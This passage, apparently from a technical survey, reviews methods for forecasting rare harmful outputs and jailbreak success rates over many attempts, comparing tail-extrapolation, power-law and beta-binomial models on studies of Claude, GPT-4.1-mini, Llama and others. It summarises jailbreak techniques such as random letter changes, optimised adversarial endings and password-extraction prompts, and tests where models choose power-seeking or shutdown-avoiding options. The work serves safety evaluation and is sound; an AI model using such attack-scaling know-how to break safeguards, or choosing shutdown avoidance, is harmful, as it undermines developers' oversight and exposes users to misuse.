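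Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the method's average error from 2.0 to 1.3, while the baseline hardly improved. With 100 test prompts and a deployment of 10,000, the baseline was slightly more accurate. The best result in the paper was for misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of which were within a factor of ten.

The Gumbel-tail method outperformed the baseline most in forecasting behaviour frequency, the share of prompts above a fixed cutoff. The cutoffs ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and fewer than one prompt in m exceeded them. Small errors in the height of the tail cause large errors in this share, and the baseline was wrong by a factor of several thousand. Averaging the forecasts from 1,000 random test sets halved the Gumbel-tail error to 0.4, but a real evaluator usually has only one test set.

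These comparisons don't establish that the Gumbel limit is the right one, because the baseline uses a normal distribution, which has the same limit. The baseline differs from the Gumbel-tail method both in its shape and in using all the points instead of the top ten, and the experiments don't separate the effects of these two differences. Jones and colleagues also omit an obvious comparison for the aggregate risk, which is to calculate it from the average p of the 1,000 test prompts alone, and they don't compare their forecasts with an extrapolation of pass@k.

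### Sampled answers and misaligned choices

The stand-ins leave out most of what an evaluator wants to know, because a model can give the same dangerous information in many other sentences. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling real answers and counting those that contained the keyword. They drew 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts. They included a question only if none of the 100 prompts in a first check had a p of 0.5 or more.

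The average error was 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. Simply assuming that the highest p in the test would remain the highest in deployment gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of 3. In the cases where the worst p was below 0.5 in the test and above 0.5 in deployment, the forecast was also above 0.5 in 75% of them. This is a detection rate, and a developer would also need to know how often the forecast passes 0.5 when the deployment does not. (For the average error in p itself, the main text gives 0.172 and the appendix 0.12.)

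This result looks far better than the factor of 50 for fixed sentences, but the task was easier. The deployments were at most 100 times larger than the tests. With 100 samples, the smallest p above zero that the researchers could measure was 0.01, so errors of several powers of ten were hardly possible. The keyword is also still an imperfect proxy for harm, because checking for it would count a refusal that mentions the keyword and miss a dangerous answer that avoids it.

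The true values in this test are measured rates, so they also contain sampling noise. If every one of 10,000 prompts had a p of 0.02, the highest rate measured from 100 answers each would usually be about 0.09. A forecast could therefore match the highest measured rate in deployment and still be well above the highest real p.

The experiments on misaligned choices tested how a model behaves without an attacker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales, medicine and education. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a business uses to adapt a model to its own use. The same model then answered 107 two-option questions under these prompts. One option in each question involved seeking power, avoiding a shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, and p is the probability that the model chooses that option.

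The errors were small for both methods, partly because p was often large to begin with. When no system prompt in the test had pushed p above 0.5, the error rose to 0.19 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.28 for the baseline. The two methods did about equally well on averages and similar summaries over ten questions at a time. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect what it does in open-ended tasks.

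The forecasts were also tested on a practical decision. A tester with a fixed budget wants the most effective attack prompt, and can buy many prompts from the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku or fewer from the more capable Sonnet. Over 223 combinations of budget, price and test size, choosing by forecast gave the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was better more often. When the two models' most effective prompts differed in effectiveness by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

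### The noise in ten points

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a line through ten points depends heavily on which prompts are in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the resulting error for the ideal case in which the tail is straight. Their unit of error is the amount ψ rises when prompts become e (about 2.7) times rarer, which is 0.18 in the worked example. With 44 test prompts and 891 deployment prompts, the root-mean-square error is 3.2 units.

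The error depends mainly on how many times larger the deployment is than the test, so nearly the same figure applies to a test of 1,000 prompts and a deployment of 20,000. In the worked example, the forecast for 20,000 prompts is p = 0.004. If that forecast is wrong by 3.2 units, the true worst p is either about 0.05 or about 0.00007. Even a perfect fit would leave some of this error, because the worst prompt in a deployment depends on chance.

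The forecast is also too high on average, for two reasons. First, the method treats the top scores as more common than they typically are. Its estimate of the share of prompts above a given score, i/(m + 1), is right on average, but the fit uses logarithms, and the logarithm of the true share is on average lower than the logarithm of the estimate. Second, the method fits log S to the scores instead of the scores to log S, which makes the forecast climb faster as prompts become rarer unless the ten points lie exactly on a line. With 44 test prompts and 891 in deployment, the average forecast matches the worst score expected in a deployment about 2.7 times as large.

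This bias is consistent with the results on Claude, where only a minority of forecasts were too low and the overestimates in the tests on attack prompts grew as the forecasts extended further. Overstating the risk is the safer error, but the size of the bias changes with the number of points and the size of the deployment, so a developer can't treat it as a fixed safety margin. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that exactly remove the bias when the tail is straight.

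More data would not help if the trend stops being linear at scales larger than the test. Jones and colleagues checked deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than the test, because checking larger ones would have taken millions or billions of prompts. They argue that going further requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extrapolating over six orders of magnitude, twice as far as their longest check.

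### Tests on other models

Schwarzer and Niekum also ran an independent test on eleven open-weight models from 2025, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They used 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a dataset of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. Here p is the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. They used 44 test prompts at a time to forecast the highest p in larger sets, and repeated this 200 times for each set size.

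For every model, the median forecast was too low at some deployment size. At the deployment size where each model's forecast fell furthest short, the true worst p ranged from 5 times the forecast for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 246 times for the 27-billion-parameter version. The shortfall showed no consistent trend with model size.

The test is harsh partly because it reports the worst deployment size for each model. With only 44 prompts, the top ten are also almost a quarter of the data, so the line describes much more than the tail. The first word of a reply is a narrow measure of harm. But the prompts came from real users, whereas in the main tests on Claude, all the attack prompts for each question came from a single instruction to one model.

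The forecast can go from too low to too high as the number of test prompts grows. In a separate analysis of WildChat prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum varied the number of test prompts and kept the deployment ten times larger. For the probability of a harmful word, the forecast was on average 2.5 units too low with 1,000 test prompts, 0.4 too high with 5,000 and 3.4 too high with 25,000. They suspect that ψ has an upper limit in this data, so the true curve flattens while the forecast line keeps rising. In that case the tail of ψ would be Weibull rather than Gumbel, and the highest possible p would be below 1. The errors varied too much to confirm this explanation.

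The forecast can also fail because the test lacks a rare kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum told a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to keep a password secret and sent it prompts that tried to extract it. About one prompt in 300 ended with text optimised by computer to break the model. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The typical forecast error was a factor of nearly 60. No method of fitting the common prompts can solve this if those prompts carry no information about the rare ones.

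Their remedy is to fine-tune the model to make the line's forecasts accurate. This reduced the typical error on new passwords to a factor of about 1.8 and also made leaks far less likely. The training needs sets of example prompts as large as a deployment, and it has to include the rare kind of attack that later tests might miss.

Schwarzer and Niekum fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, whose tail index ξ is free to vary, to the top ten scores. They report only how much the fine-tuning improved its forecasts, so it is unclear whether a free index would have been more accurate than the straight line. With ten exceedances, Smith's formula gives ξ a standard error of about 0.3, so the extra flexibility could easily make forecasts less accurate in tests of this size.

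Nobody appears to have published a test of the Gumbel-tail forecast on a leading model from 2026. The closest work is *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), which studies excessively long outputs from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eshra and colleagues searched for prompts that produced progressively longer outputs and tracked how rare those prompts were, so they measured the tail rather than extrapolating it. Their prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and they warn against reading the resulting probabilities as rates in real use.

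### Rewordings and unseen prompts

A forecast of the worst prompt also depends on whether rewordings of the same request count as different prompts. Angell and colleagues had xAI's model Grok-3 reword each of 309 requests from StrongREJECT 25 times, including the one about xenophobic attitudes, and p often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated p was zero with the original wording and 0.14 with a rewording that asked for ways to "degrade" someone.

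The highest of 25 estimates may be high by luck, so Angell and colleagues checked the most dangerous rewordings by sampling answers to them directly. For 100 of the requests, they counted how many gave at least one harmful answer in 100 samples.

| Model | Original wording | Most dangerous of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

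A benchmark with one wording per request can therefore miss most of the upper tail. These results also cast doubt on treating a request as having a single p, even if users don't change what they ask for or how they ask it.

Angell and colleagues then made their own forecast from the 7,725 rewordings. They put a random 30% in a test set and the rest in a deployment set. They forecast the chance that the worst of n new prompts exceeds τ as 1 − F(τ)^n, where F(τ) is the share of test prompts at or below τ. They describe this as extreme value theory, but it uses none of the limit theorems and fits no curve to the tail. In their plots, the forecasts agreed well with the deployment set results.

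Here p measures complete answers that a judge has labelled harmful, which is an advantage over the work on Claude. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate p with little compute, and suggest that such estimates could replace the stand-ins in the Gumbel-tail method. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar proposal for a different estimator.

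The drawback is that the method gives no chance to any p above the highest in the test. Above that value F(τ) is 1, so the forecast risk is zero for any number of prompts. With about 2,300 test prompts and 5,400 in deployment, the forecast drops from 90% just below the highest test value to 0% just above it. In a random split, the most dangerous prompt has a 70% chance of being in the larger deployment set, so in most splits an event would happen that the method had given no chance. The Gumbel-tail method avoids this problem, but its curve may be wrong.

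Almost every "unseen" prompt in the deployment set is also a rewording of a request already in the test. Each request has 25 rewordings, and the chance that the split puts all of them in the deployment set is about 1 in 7,500. To measure how well the forecast works for new requests, the researchers would have to keep all the rewordings of a request on the same side of the split.

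## Forecasting attack success over many attempts from a few

At large k, the growth of ASR@k comes from prompts whose harm probability p is close to zero, and not from the most dangerous ones. In December 2024 Hughes and colleagues reported, in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, that this growth often follows a simple curve. They attacked versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 many times per request, with a slightly altered prompt on each attempt. For most of these models, as Schaeffer and colleagues restate the finding,

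−log(ASR@k) ≈ a·k^(−b),

where a and b are positive constants. Both depend on the model and on whether the attack used text, images or audio. Brown and colleagues had found the same pattern earlier in 2024 for pass@k on mathematics problems.

When x is just below 1, −log x is almost equal to 1 − x. So once most prompts have produced a harmful output, the formula implies that the *unbroken share*, 1 − ASR@k, shrinks in proportion to k^(−b). With b = 0.4, making ten times as many attempts divides the unbroken share by 2.5.

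### Why the average follows a power law

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this is puzzling, because no single prompt behaves this way. The chance that a prompt stays unbroken after k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. With p = 0.01, it is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. A power law with b = 0.4 would lower it only from 37% to 15% over the same range.

This happens because p varies enormously between prompts. After k attempts, nearly all prompts with p far above 1/k have broken and almost none with p far below it have, so the unbroken share is close to the share of prompts with p below 1/k. If that share shrinks as a power of 1/k, the average follows a power law, even though each prompt's chance of remaining unbroken falls exponentially with k.

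To make this exact, let f(p) be the density of harm probabilities across prompts, so that

1 − ASR@k = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. When k is large, (1 − p)^k is nearly e^(−kp) for small p, and it is negligible unless p is of the order of 1/k or less. Only the density near zero then matters. Suppose that it behaves like c·p^(b−1) there. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, substitute z = kp, which turns the integral into

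c·k^(−b) ∫ z^(b−1) e^(−z) dz = c·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where the integral over z runs from 0 to infinity. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole, and here it contributes only a constant. For b = 0.4, the result is that the unbroken share equals 0.89 times the share of prompts with p below 1/k.

Schaeffer and colleagues also state that, conversely, if the unbroken share follows k^(−b) at large k, the density near zero must behave like p^(b−1). This is because the integral is close to a Laplace transform of f, and a classical theorem links the behaviour of such a transform at large k to the behaviour of f near zero. The theorem implies that the share of prompts with p below x must shrink like x^b as x approaches zero. Deriving the density from that share requires a mild regularity condition, which excludes densities that keep oscillating as p approaches zero.

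When b is below 1, the density of p grows without limit as p approaches zero, so very resistant prompts are common. If every p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, b is 1. If no prompt has a p below some positive minimum, there is no power law, and the share of prompts still unbroken eventually falls exponentially as attempts increase.

Llama 3 8B was an exception in the original data, with −log(ASR@k) falling faster than any power of k. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack succeeded on every prompt within the sampling budget, so this model had no group of prompts with p near zero to slow the decline.

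Results on any fixed list of prompts eventually depart from a power law, as they do for Llama 3 8B. A benchmark of 159 prompts has a smallest positive p, and the power law cannot continue once k is well above the inverse of that value. The law therefore describes either a limited range of k or the much larger population from which the prompts came.

The value of b also depends on the benchmark as much as on the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two reasons why p might have the required shape: designers choose problems with a wide spread of difficulty, and researchers take more interest in datasets that show a tidy pattern. Neither is a reason to expect that the requests a deployed model receives will have the same b as a benchmark.

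### The wait for the first harmful output

Extreme value theory does have a natural place here, though it applies to waiting times and not to harm labels. Pick a prompt at random and let T be the number of attempts up to and including the first harmful output. T exceeds k exactly when the first k attempts all fail, so

Pr(T > k) = 1 − ASR@k.

If the share of prompts still unbroken after k attempts follows k^(−b), then T, the number of attempts needed to break a prompt, has a Pareto tail with tail index ξ = 1/b. As n grows, the largest T among n prompts, divided by n^(1/b), approaches a Fréchet distribution. T takes only whole values, but it has no upper bound, so the obstacle that rules out a limiting distribution for yes-or-no labels does not arise.

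With b = 0.4 the tail index is 2.5, which means the tail is extremely heavy. Doubling the number of prompts makes the longest wait about 2^2.5, or 5.7, times as long, and using ten times as many makes it about 316 times as long. The heavy tail comes entirely from mixing prompts with different p, because the wait for a single prompt with fixed p has a nearly exponential tail.

The average wait is infinite whenever b is 1 or less. Meir and colleagues show how this affects someone with a limited budget of attempts and a large pool of problems. If the solver stays with each problem until it is solved, the number solved grows only as the budget to the power b. With b = 0.4, doubling the budget yields 32% more solutions, because a few very hard problems use up most of the attempts. If the solver instead tries each problem once before returning to the unsolved ones, the number solved grows in proportion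 to the budget while untried problems remain. Meir and colleagues prove that no other way of allocating independent attempts does better. Their experiments cover programming, mathematics and general knowledge, but the argument also applies to an attacker with a long list of harmful requests.

The Fréchet limit also requires every prompt to produce a harmful output eventually. If p is exactly zero for some prompts, their wait is infinite, and the longest wait in a large enough set of prompts is infinite too.

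### Fitting a beta distribution

To forecast ASR@k beyond the number of samples per prompt, two groups use a *beta-binomial model*. They assume that p varies across prompts according to a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1),

and that the attempts on each prompt are independent. The parameters α and β are positive. Near p = 0 only the first factor matters, so α plays the role of b.

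The model replaces the observed rate for each prompt with a probability for each count. If none of 100 attempts on a prompt succeeded, it does not conclude that p is zero. It calculates how likely such a result is for a p drawn from the beta distribution. The fit then picks the α and β that make all the observed counts together most probable. The unbroken share after k attempts has an exact formula, which *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives as a standard integral:

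1 − ASR@k = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y).

Feng and colleagues call their version SABER. For a large number of attempts N, they simplify the exact formula to a power law,

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)]·N^(−α).

The constant in square brackets depends on β, which describes prompts far from zero and has little to do with large N. Feng and colleagues therefore usually remove it. A test with n attempts per prompt already measures ASR@n directly, and dividing the power law at N by the same law at n leaves the *anchored* form

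ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)·(n/N)^α.

Suppose 100 attempts break half the prompts and the fitted α is 0.4. The unbroken share shrinks by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5, over the next tenfold increase in attempts, so the forecast for ASR@1,000 is 80%. An α of 0.3 would give 75%, and an α of 0.5 would give 84%. The curve of Hughes and colleagues, with b = 0.4 and the same starting point, gives 76%. The two curves agree only as ASR approaches 100%.

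The anchored form is a peaks-over-threshold forecast for the waiting time T. The threshold is n, the share of waits above it is 1 − ASR@n, and those waits have a Pareto tail with index 1/α. In an ordinary tail fit, the analyst estimates the index from the sizes of the exceedances. But when testing stops after n attempts, the analyst knows how many waits exceed n but not by how much. The analyst therefore has to estimate α from the prompts that broke within n attempts and rely on the beta distribution to link them to the rest.

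### How accurate the forecasts were

Feng and colleagues tested SABER and the simple method of inserting each prompt's observed rate on the same twelve combinations of attack, target and judge. Both methods predicted ASR@1,000 from 100 attempts per request. The abstract gives an average error of 1.66 points for SABER and 12.04 for the simple method, and the twelve rows of the main table average to those values. The introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25 points, which the table does not support. Elsewhere the paper reports errors of 1.8 and 9.4 points for the same test size and target, without explaining the difference.

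In five of the twelve combinations, the attack succeeded on over 98% of requests within 1,000 attempts, so a forecast is unlikely to be far off. The table shows the six combinations in which it succeeded on fewer than 95%. Across these six, the average forecasting error was 2.5 percentage points for SABER and 17 for the simple method.

| Attack | Target | Judge | Fitted α | SABER forecast | Measured ASR@1,000 |
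|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained adversarial endings | GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | 0.16 | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| Trained adversarial endings | GPT-4.1-mini | Prompted model | 0.15 | 70.0% | 72.2% |
| Random letter changes | GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | 0.37 | 89.4% | 92.6% |
| Random letter changes | GPT-4.1-mini | Prompted model | 0.31 | 82.5% | 88.6% |
| Random letter changes | Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted model | 0.54 | 88.9% | 88.0% |
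| Trained rewriting | Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted model | 0.51 | 90.6% | 92.7% |

The random letter changes overtook the trained endings against GPT-4.1-mini because their fitted α is larger. Each tenfold increase in attempts leaves 69% of the unbroken requests unbroken with α = 0.16, and 43% with α = 0.37, so risk grows faster with the number of attempts when α is larger. Feng and colleagues state the reverse when discussing how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate, but that is inconsistent with their own formula. Under the formula, if 100 attempts break half the prompts, breaking 95% takes about 1,800 attempts with α = 0.8 and about 32,000 with α = 0.4.

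The exponent α also depends on the judge. For random letter changes against Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.81 with the HarmBench classifier and 0.54 with the prompted model.

SABER's forecasts were too low in nine of the twelve combinations and too high in two. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that SABER tends to underestimate and have not found the cause. These underestimates give false reassurance, though far less than the simple method does.

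They also tested whether the counts were consistent with a beta distribution. Nine combinations passed, one was marginal and two failed. The marginal one had the largest forecast error, 6 points. Passing supports the extrapolation only modestly, because these tests compare the whole range of counts with the model, and nearly all prompts with p far below 1/100 produce the same count, zero.

All the measured success rates stop at 1,000 attempts. When the test used 50 attempts per request instead of 100, the forecast covered a factor of 20 and its average error was 2.3 points. Forecasting from 1,000 attempts to a million would cover a factor of 1,000, and nobody has checked SABER over that range. An error in α also matters more as the range grows. In the example with half the prompts unbroken after 100 attempts, 3.2% remain unbroken after a million if α = 0.3, and 0.5% if α = 0.5.

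### Regression and adaptive sampling

Kazdan and colleagues proposed the beta-binomial fit in October 2025 as an alternative to a common shortcut. In that shortcut, evaluators estimate pass@k for every k up to the number of samples, plot the estimates on logarithmic scales, fit a straight line to them by ordinary least squares, and extend the line to larger k.

That kind of regression assumes independent points with equally large errors. These points are not independent, because they all come from the same samples. For a single prompt with some successes and some failures, the estimate at one value of k determines the estimates at all the others. The errors also differ greatly in size. With 100 samples for a prompt with p = 0.01, the standard deviation of the estimate is 1 percentage point at k = 1 and 48 points at k = 100. Kazdan and colleagues add that some datasets follow no power law,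 and that where one exists, it may appear only at values of k larger than those tested.

Feng and colleagues' comparison is weaker evidence against Hughes and colleagues' method than it seems, because the regression they print is not the one Hughes and colleagues use. It makes log(pass@k) a straight line in log k, so the forecast eventually exceeds 100%, and Feng and colleagues report capping some forecasts there. Hughes and colleagues take the logarithm of −log(ASR@k) instead, so their curve can never exceed 100%. Feng and colleagues also fitted Hughes and colleagues' form, as a third variant of SABER, and found it less accurate than the anchored variant.

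Kazdan and colleagues also changed how the evaluator divides samples among prompts. An easy prompt's pass@1,000 is practically the same whether its p is 0.25 or 0.75, so further attempts on it are wasted. Their rule always picks the prompt with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by the fewest attempts. A prompt that succeeds is not picked again until all the others have at least as many successes, so the samples go to the prompts that keep failing.

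For a related, simpler estimator, they derive the ideal number of attempts on a prompt, which is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2k−1). This is largest at p = 1/(2k), or one in 2,000 when k is 1,000. An evaluator cannot apply the formula directly without knowing p, but the adaptive rule comes closer to it than an equal split does. Unlike the regression, the beta-binomial fit can handle the unequal numbers of attempts that result.

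The combined method was generally the most accurate in tests on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests, which used 10,000 recorded attempts per prompt as the reference. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the alternatives'. Kazdan and colleagues say they could not easily tell from these data how much of the benefit came from adaptive sampling and how much from the better fit.

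They therefore also used artificial data, and give exact errors for one case. It has 64 problems, a total of 256 attempts, and values of p drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Converted from mean squared errors into typical errors, the results for pass@1,000 are:

| Method | Equal split of attempts | Adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial fit | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| Earlier method of Schaeffer and colleagues | 17 points | 5 points |

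The earlier method sorts the observed rates into bins and fits a beta distribution to the bins, which puts too much weight near zero. But a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 is a beta distribution with α = β = 1. The test therefore shows how well the new method works when its main assumption is exactly true, which may not hold for real prompts.

### How far the counts constrain the forecast

Even when a distribution fits a small test well, a different one might fit equally well and give another forecast. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that this is usually possible. With n attempts per prompt, the counts determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n. ASR@k also depends on the averages of higher powers, up to p^k. For every k above n, there are two distributions of p that produce exactly the same pattern of counts, even over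 infinitely many prompts, but have different values of ASR@k.

Singh and Singh compare an even spread of p between 0 and 1 with a distribution that allows only a limited set of values. With 64 attempts per prompt, both give the same distribution of success counts. However, the share of prompts still unbroken after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), a power law, under the even spread, while it eventually falls exponentially under the other distribution. They also construct two smooth densities that give identical counts but have different exponents, 1 and 2. In both cases, testing more prompts with the same number of attempts per prompt could not show which distribution is correct.

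If the evaluator knows only that ASR@100 is 50%, then ASR@1,000 can be anywhere from 50%, if half the prompts never fail, to 99.9%, if every prompt has the same p of 0.7%. The 80% forecast comes from the assumed shape of the distribution. The full set of counts would usually narrow the range considerably.

To see by how much, Singh and Singh used records of 10,000 attempts per task by two Llama 3 models on mathematics and programming tasks. They calculated the full range of values for the share of tasks still unsolved after 1,000 attempts that were consistent with the counts from 16 or 64 attempts per task. These ranges assume an unlimited supply of similar tasks, so they reflect only the uncertainty from having few attempts at each task.

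| Tasks and model | Measured unsolved share | Possible range from 16 attempts | Possible range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 17% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 71% | 50% to 78% | 71% |

The theorem is therefore less discouraging in practice than it first appears. Sixteen attempts per task leave a wide range of possible answers in most rows, but 64 nearly determine the answer for k = 1,000. However, a real benchmark has only about a hundred tasks, and their counts are noisy. Singh and Singh give a simple interval that assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution and uses only the share of tasks with no success. For the first row, with 16 attempts on each of 128 tasks, it typically runs from almost zero to 42%.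 They have not yet worked out a tighter interval that uses all the counts and allows for sampling error.

These results qualify a recommendation by Feng and colleagues. In their simulations with a fixed total of 10,000 attempts, the estimate of α was most precise with ten attempts on each of 1,000 prompts. That result holds when p follows a beta distribution. When p may not, ten attempts per prompt give almost no information about its distribution near zero, and additional prompts cannot supply that information.

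### One curve for both ends of the range

A beta distribution describes all success rates from 0 to 1 with two parameters, so prompts with high success rates affect the forecast for prompts with rates near zero. In the GSM8K data, one task out of 127 succeeded 13 times in 10,000 attempts, and all the others had success rates above 20%. That one task accounts for the entire share of tasks expected to remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, about 0.2%. The beta distribution that best fits the counts from 64 attempts mostly reflects the 126 easy tasks and puts almost no probability near zero. It forecasts an unsolved share of 0.001%, which is about 200 times too low.

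The error in pass@1,000 is only 0.2 percentage points, which would barely be noticeable in the averages that Feng and colleagues report. But it would matter to a developer who wanted to know whether any request remained safe after 1,000 attempts. On the other three sets of tasks, the forecasts of the unsolved share were instead too high, at 8.7%, 4.3% and 72%, compared with reference values of 6.6%, 3.0% and 68%. (The references differ slightly from those in the table because Singh and Singh adjusted the recorded rates so that no task had a rate of exactly zero.) For harmful requests, overestimating this share would make ASR@k look too low.

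Schaeffer and colleagues had encountered a related problem. In most of their data the highest p was far below 1, for example 0.01 or 0.1, so a standard beta distribution, which extends to 1, fitted poorly. They added a third parameter for the upper limit. Kazdan and colleagues found a better way to estimate that parameter but report that it did not improve the forecasts.

A beta distribution also has only one exponent near zero. Kazdan and colleagues warn that the unbroken share could be the sum of two power laws, with a large term that fades quickly and a small one that fades slowly. Suppose that from ten attempts onwards it is

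k^(−0.5) + 0.02·k^(−0.1).

The share falls from 33% after ten attempts to 11% after 100, which looks like a single power law with an exponent of 0.47. Extending that law to a million attempts gives 0.15%. The true figure is 0.60%, four times as high, because the second term is by then much the larger. A benchmark could produce such a sum if it mixes a large group of requests that the model refuses unreliably with a small group that it refuses very consistently.

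Kazdan and colleagues raise this as an objection to regression, but the beta-binomial fit has the same weakness. If the second group is small and almost never fails within the test, it has little influence on α. Adaptive sampling helps because it makes more attempts on those prompts. The reference data stops at 10,000 attempts per prompt, so it would not show a change that happens later, and Kazdan and colleagues note that leading laboratories need forecasts for k several orders of magnitude higher.

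### Prompts that never fail

Filters or hard refusals can give some prompts a harm probability of exactly zero. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper on repeated testing, proves that as k grows, the success rate approaches a *ceiling* of

1 − Pr(p = 0).

A beta distribution gives no probability to any single value, including zero, so fitting one to per-prompt attack success rates assumes, regardless of the data, that no prompt is permanently safe. The forecast share of prompts that succeed at least once therefore always approaches 100% as attempts increase.

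Feng and colleagues describe a simple extension. A share π of prompts has p = 0, and the rest follow a beta distribution, so that

ASR@N ≈ (1 − π)·{1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)]·N^(−α)}.

The ceiling on attack success is now 1 − π. Kazdan and colleagues plot forecasts from a model of the same type. Including π makes the model more realistic, but π is hard to estimate because a prompt with p = 0 and a prompt with a tiny p look the same in a small test. The table compares two possible populations, one without a ceiling and one in which 20% of prompts never fail. For k ≥ 10, the share of prompts still unbroken after k attempts is k^(−0.2) in the first population and 0.2 + 0.94·k^(−0.34) in the second.

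| Attempts per prompt | ASR with no ceiling | ASR if 20% never fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 37% |
| 32 | 50% | 51% |
| 100 | 60% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 71% |
| 1 million | 94% | 79% |

With 159 randomly chosen prompts, the standard error of an ASR near 50% is about 4 percentage points, so a test with 100 attempts per prompt could not distinguish the two curves from their ASR values. Whether the fitted ceiling was 80% or 100% would depend on which model the evaluator fitted.

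The average success rate and the correlation between attempts are also not enough to predict success over many attempts. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* constructs two populations of prompts with the same average p (the chance that one attempt succeeds), 10%, and the same correlation between two attempts on a randomly chosen prompt. In the first, p follows a beta distribution with α = 0.9 and β = 8.1, and the success rate approaches a ceiling of 100% as attempts increase. In the second, 53% of prompts have p = 0.19 and the rest have p = 0, so the ceiling is 53%. The two populations have identical success rates after one attempt and after two, but the first reaches 52% after ten attempts and 90% after 100, while the second reaches 46% and 53%.

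More attempts separate these two populations, but the paper also proves that no finite test can rule out a sufficiently small p. Suppose two populations are identical except that 10% of prompts have p = 0 in the first and p = one in a million in the second. The ceiling is then 90% for the first and 100% for the second. Yet with 100 attempts on each of 300 prompts, even the best possible statistical test could hardly do better than guessing which population produced the results.

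Kazdan and colleagues simulated a clearer case, in which half the problems have p = 0.3 and half have p = 0, so the true value of pass@1,000 is almost exactly 50%. When they split the attempts equally, the beta-binomial forecast was too high because the fit treated the impossible problems as hard but solvable. Adaptive sampling put most of the budget into those problems, and the forecast for k = 1,000 quickly converged to the right value. The fitted forecast still approaches 100% as k grows, however, so it would eventually become too high again.

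A judge's false alarms can also hide a ceiling on attack success, because they give a positive measured p even to prompts that never produce a harmful response. Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the judge on the full procedure that selects among many responses, not just on single outputs.

The exact ceiling matters less for a deployment of known size than these examples may suggest. Over 1,000 attempts, a prompt with p = one in a billion is practically as safe as one with p = 0, so an evaluator forecasting ASR@1,000 need not distinguish them. The difference matters only when a developer claims that some requests are safe against any number of attempts. To support that claim, the developer would have to explain why p is zero, for example by showing that a filter always blocks the request.

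## Measuring the probability of a rare output directly

An evaluator can measure a prompt's probability of producing a harmful output, p, directly instead of forecasting it with a tail model. The chance of at least one harmful output in k samples is then 1 − (1 − p)^k, which requires no assumptions about other prompts or the shape of a tail. However, p is difficult to measure because it may be one in a million or less.

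### What plain sampling costs

Among n independent samples, the number of harmful ones has mean np and standard deviation √(np(1 − p)). The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is the relative error of the estimated p:

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np) for small p.

To bring the error down to 10%, the evaluator needs about a hundred harmful samples (np = 100). At p = 10^−4, that takes a million samples per prompt, or 313 million for all 313 StrongREJECT prompts, which is a hundred times as many as Angell and colleagues drew from each model. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that p = 10^−9 requires about 10^11 samples.

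A rough estimate takes far fewer samples. Drawing enough samples to expect about three harmful ones, which means 30,000 at p = 10^−4, gives an estimate within a factor of ten of the true p in 95% of runs. Whether that is good enough depends on k. At p = 10^−4 and k = 10,000, the chance of at least one harmful output is 63%. An error of 10% in p would put the estimate of that chance between 59% and 67%, but an error of a factor of ten could make it 10% or almost 100%.

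### Borrowing samples from a modified model

*Importance sampling* draws outputs from a modified copy of the model that produces harmful answers more often, then corrects for the change. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model produces output x, and Q(x) the probability that the copy does. The estimate from n outputs of the copy is

(1/n) Σ h(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for any other. The ratio P/Q is the output's *weight*. If the copy makes an answer 2,000 times more common, each appearance counts as only 1/2,000 of a harmful output. The estimate is right on average as long as the copy can produce every harmful output that the original can.

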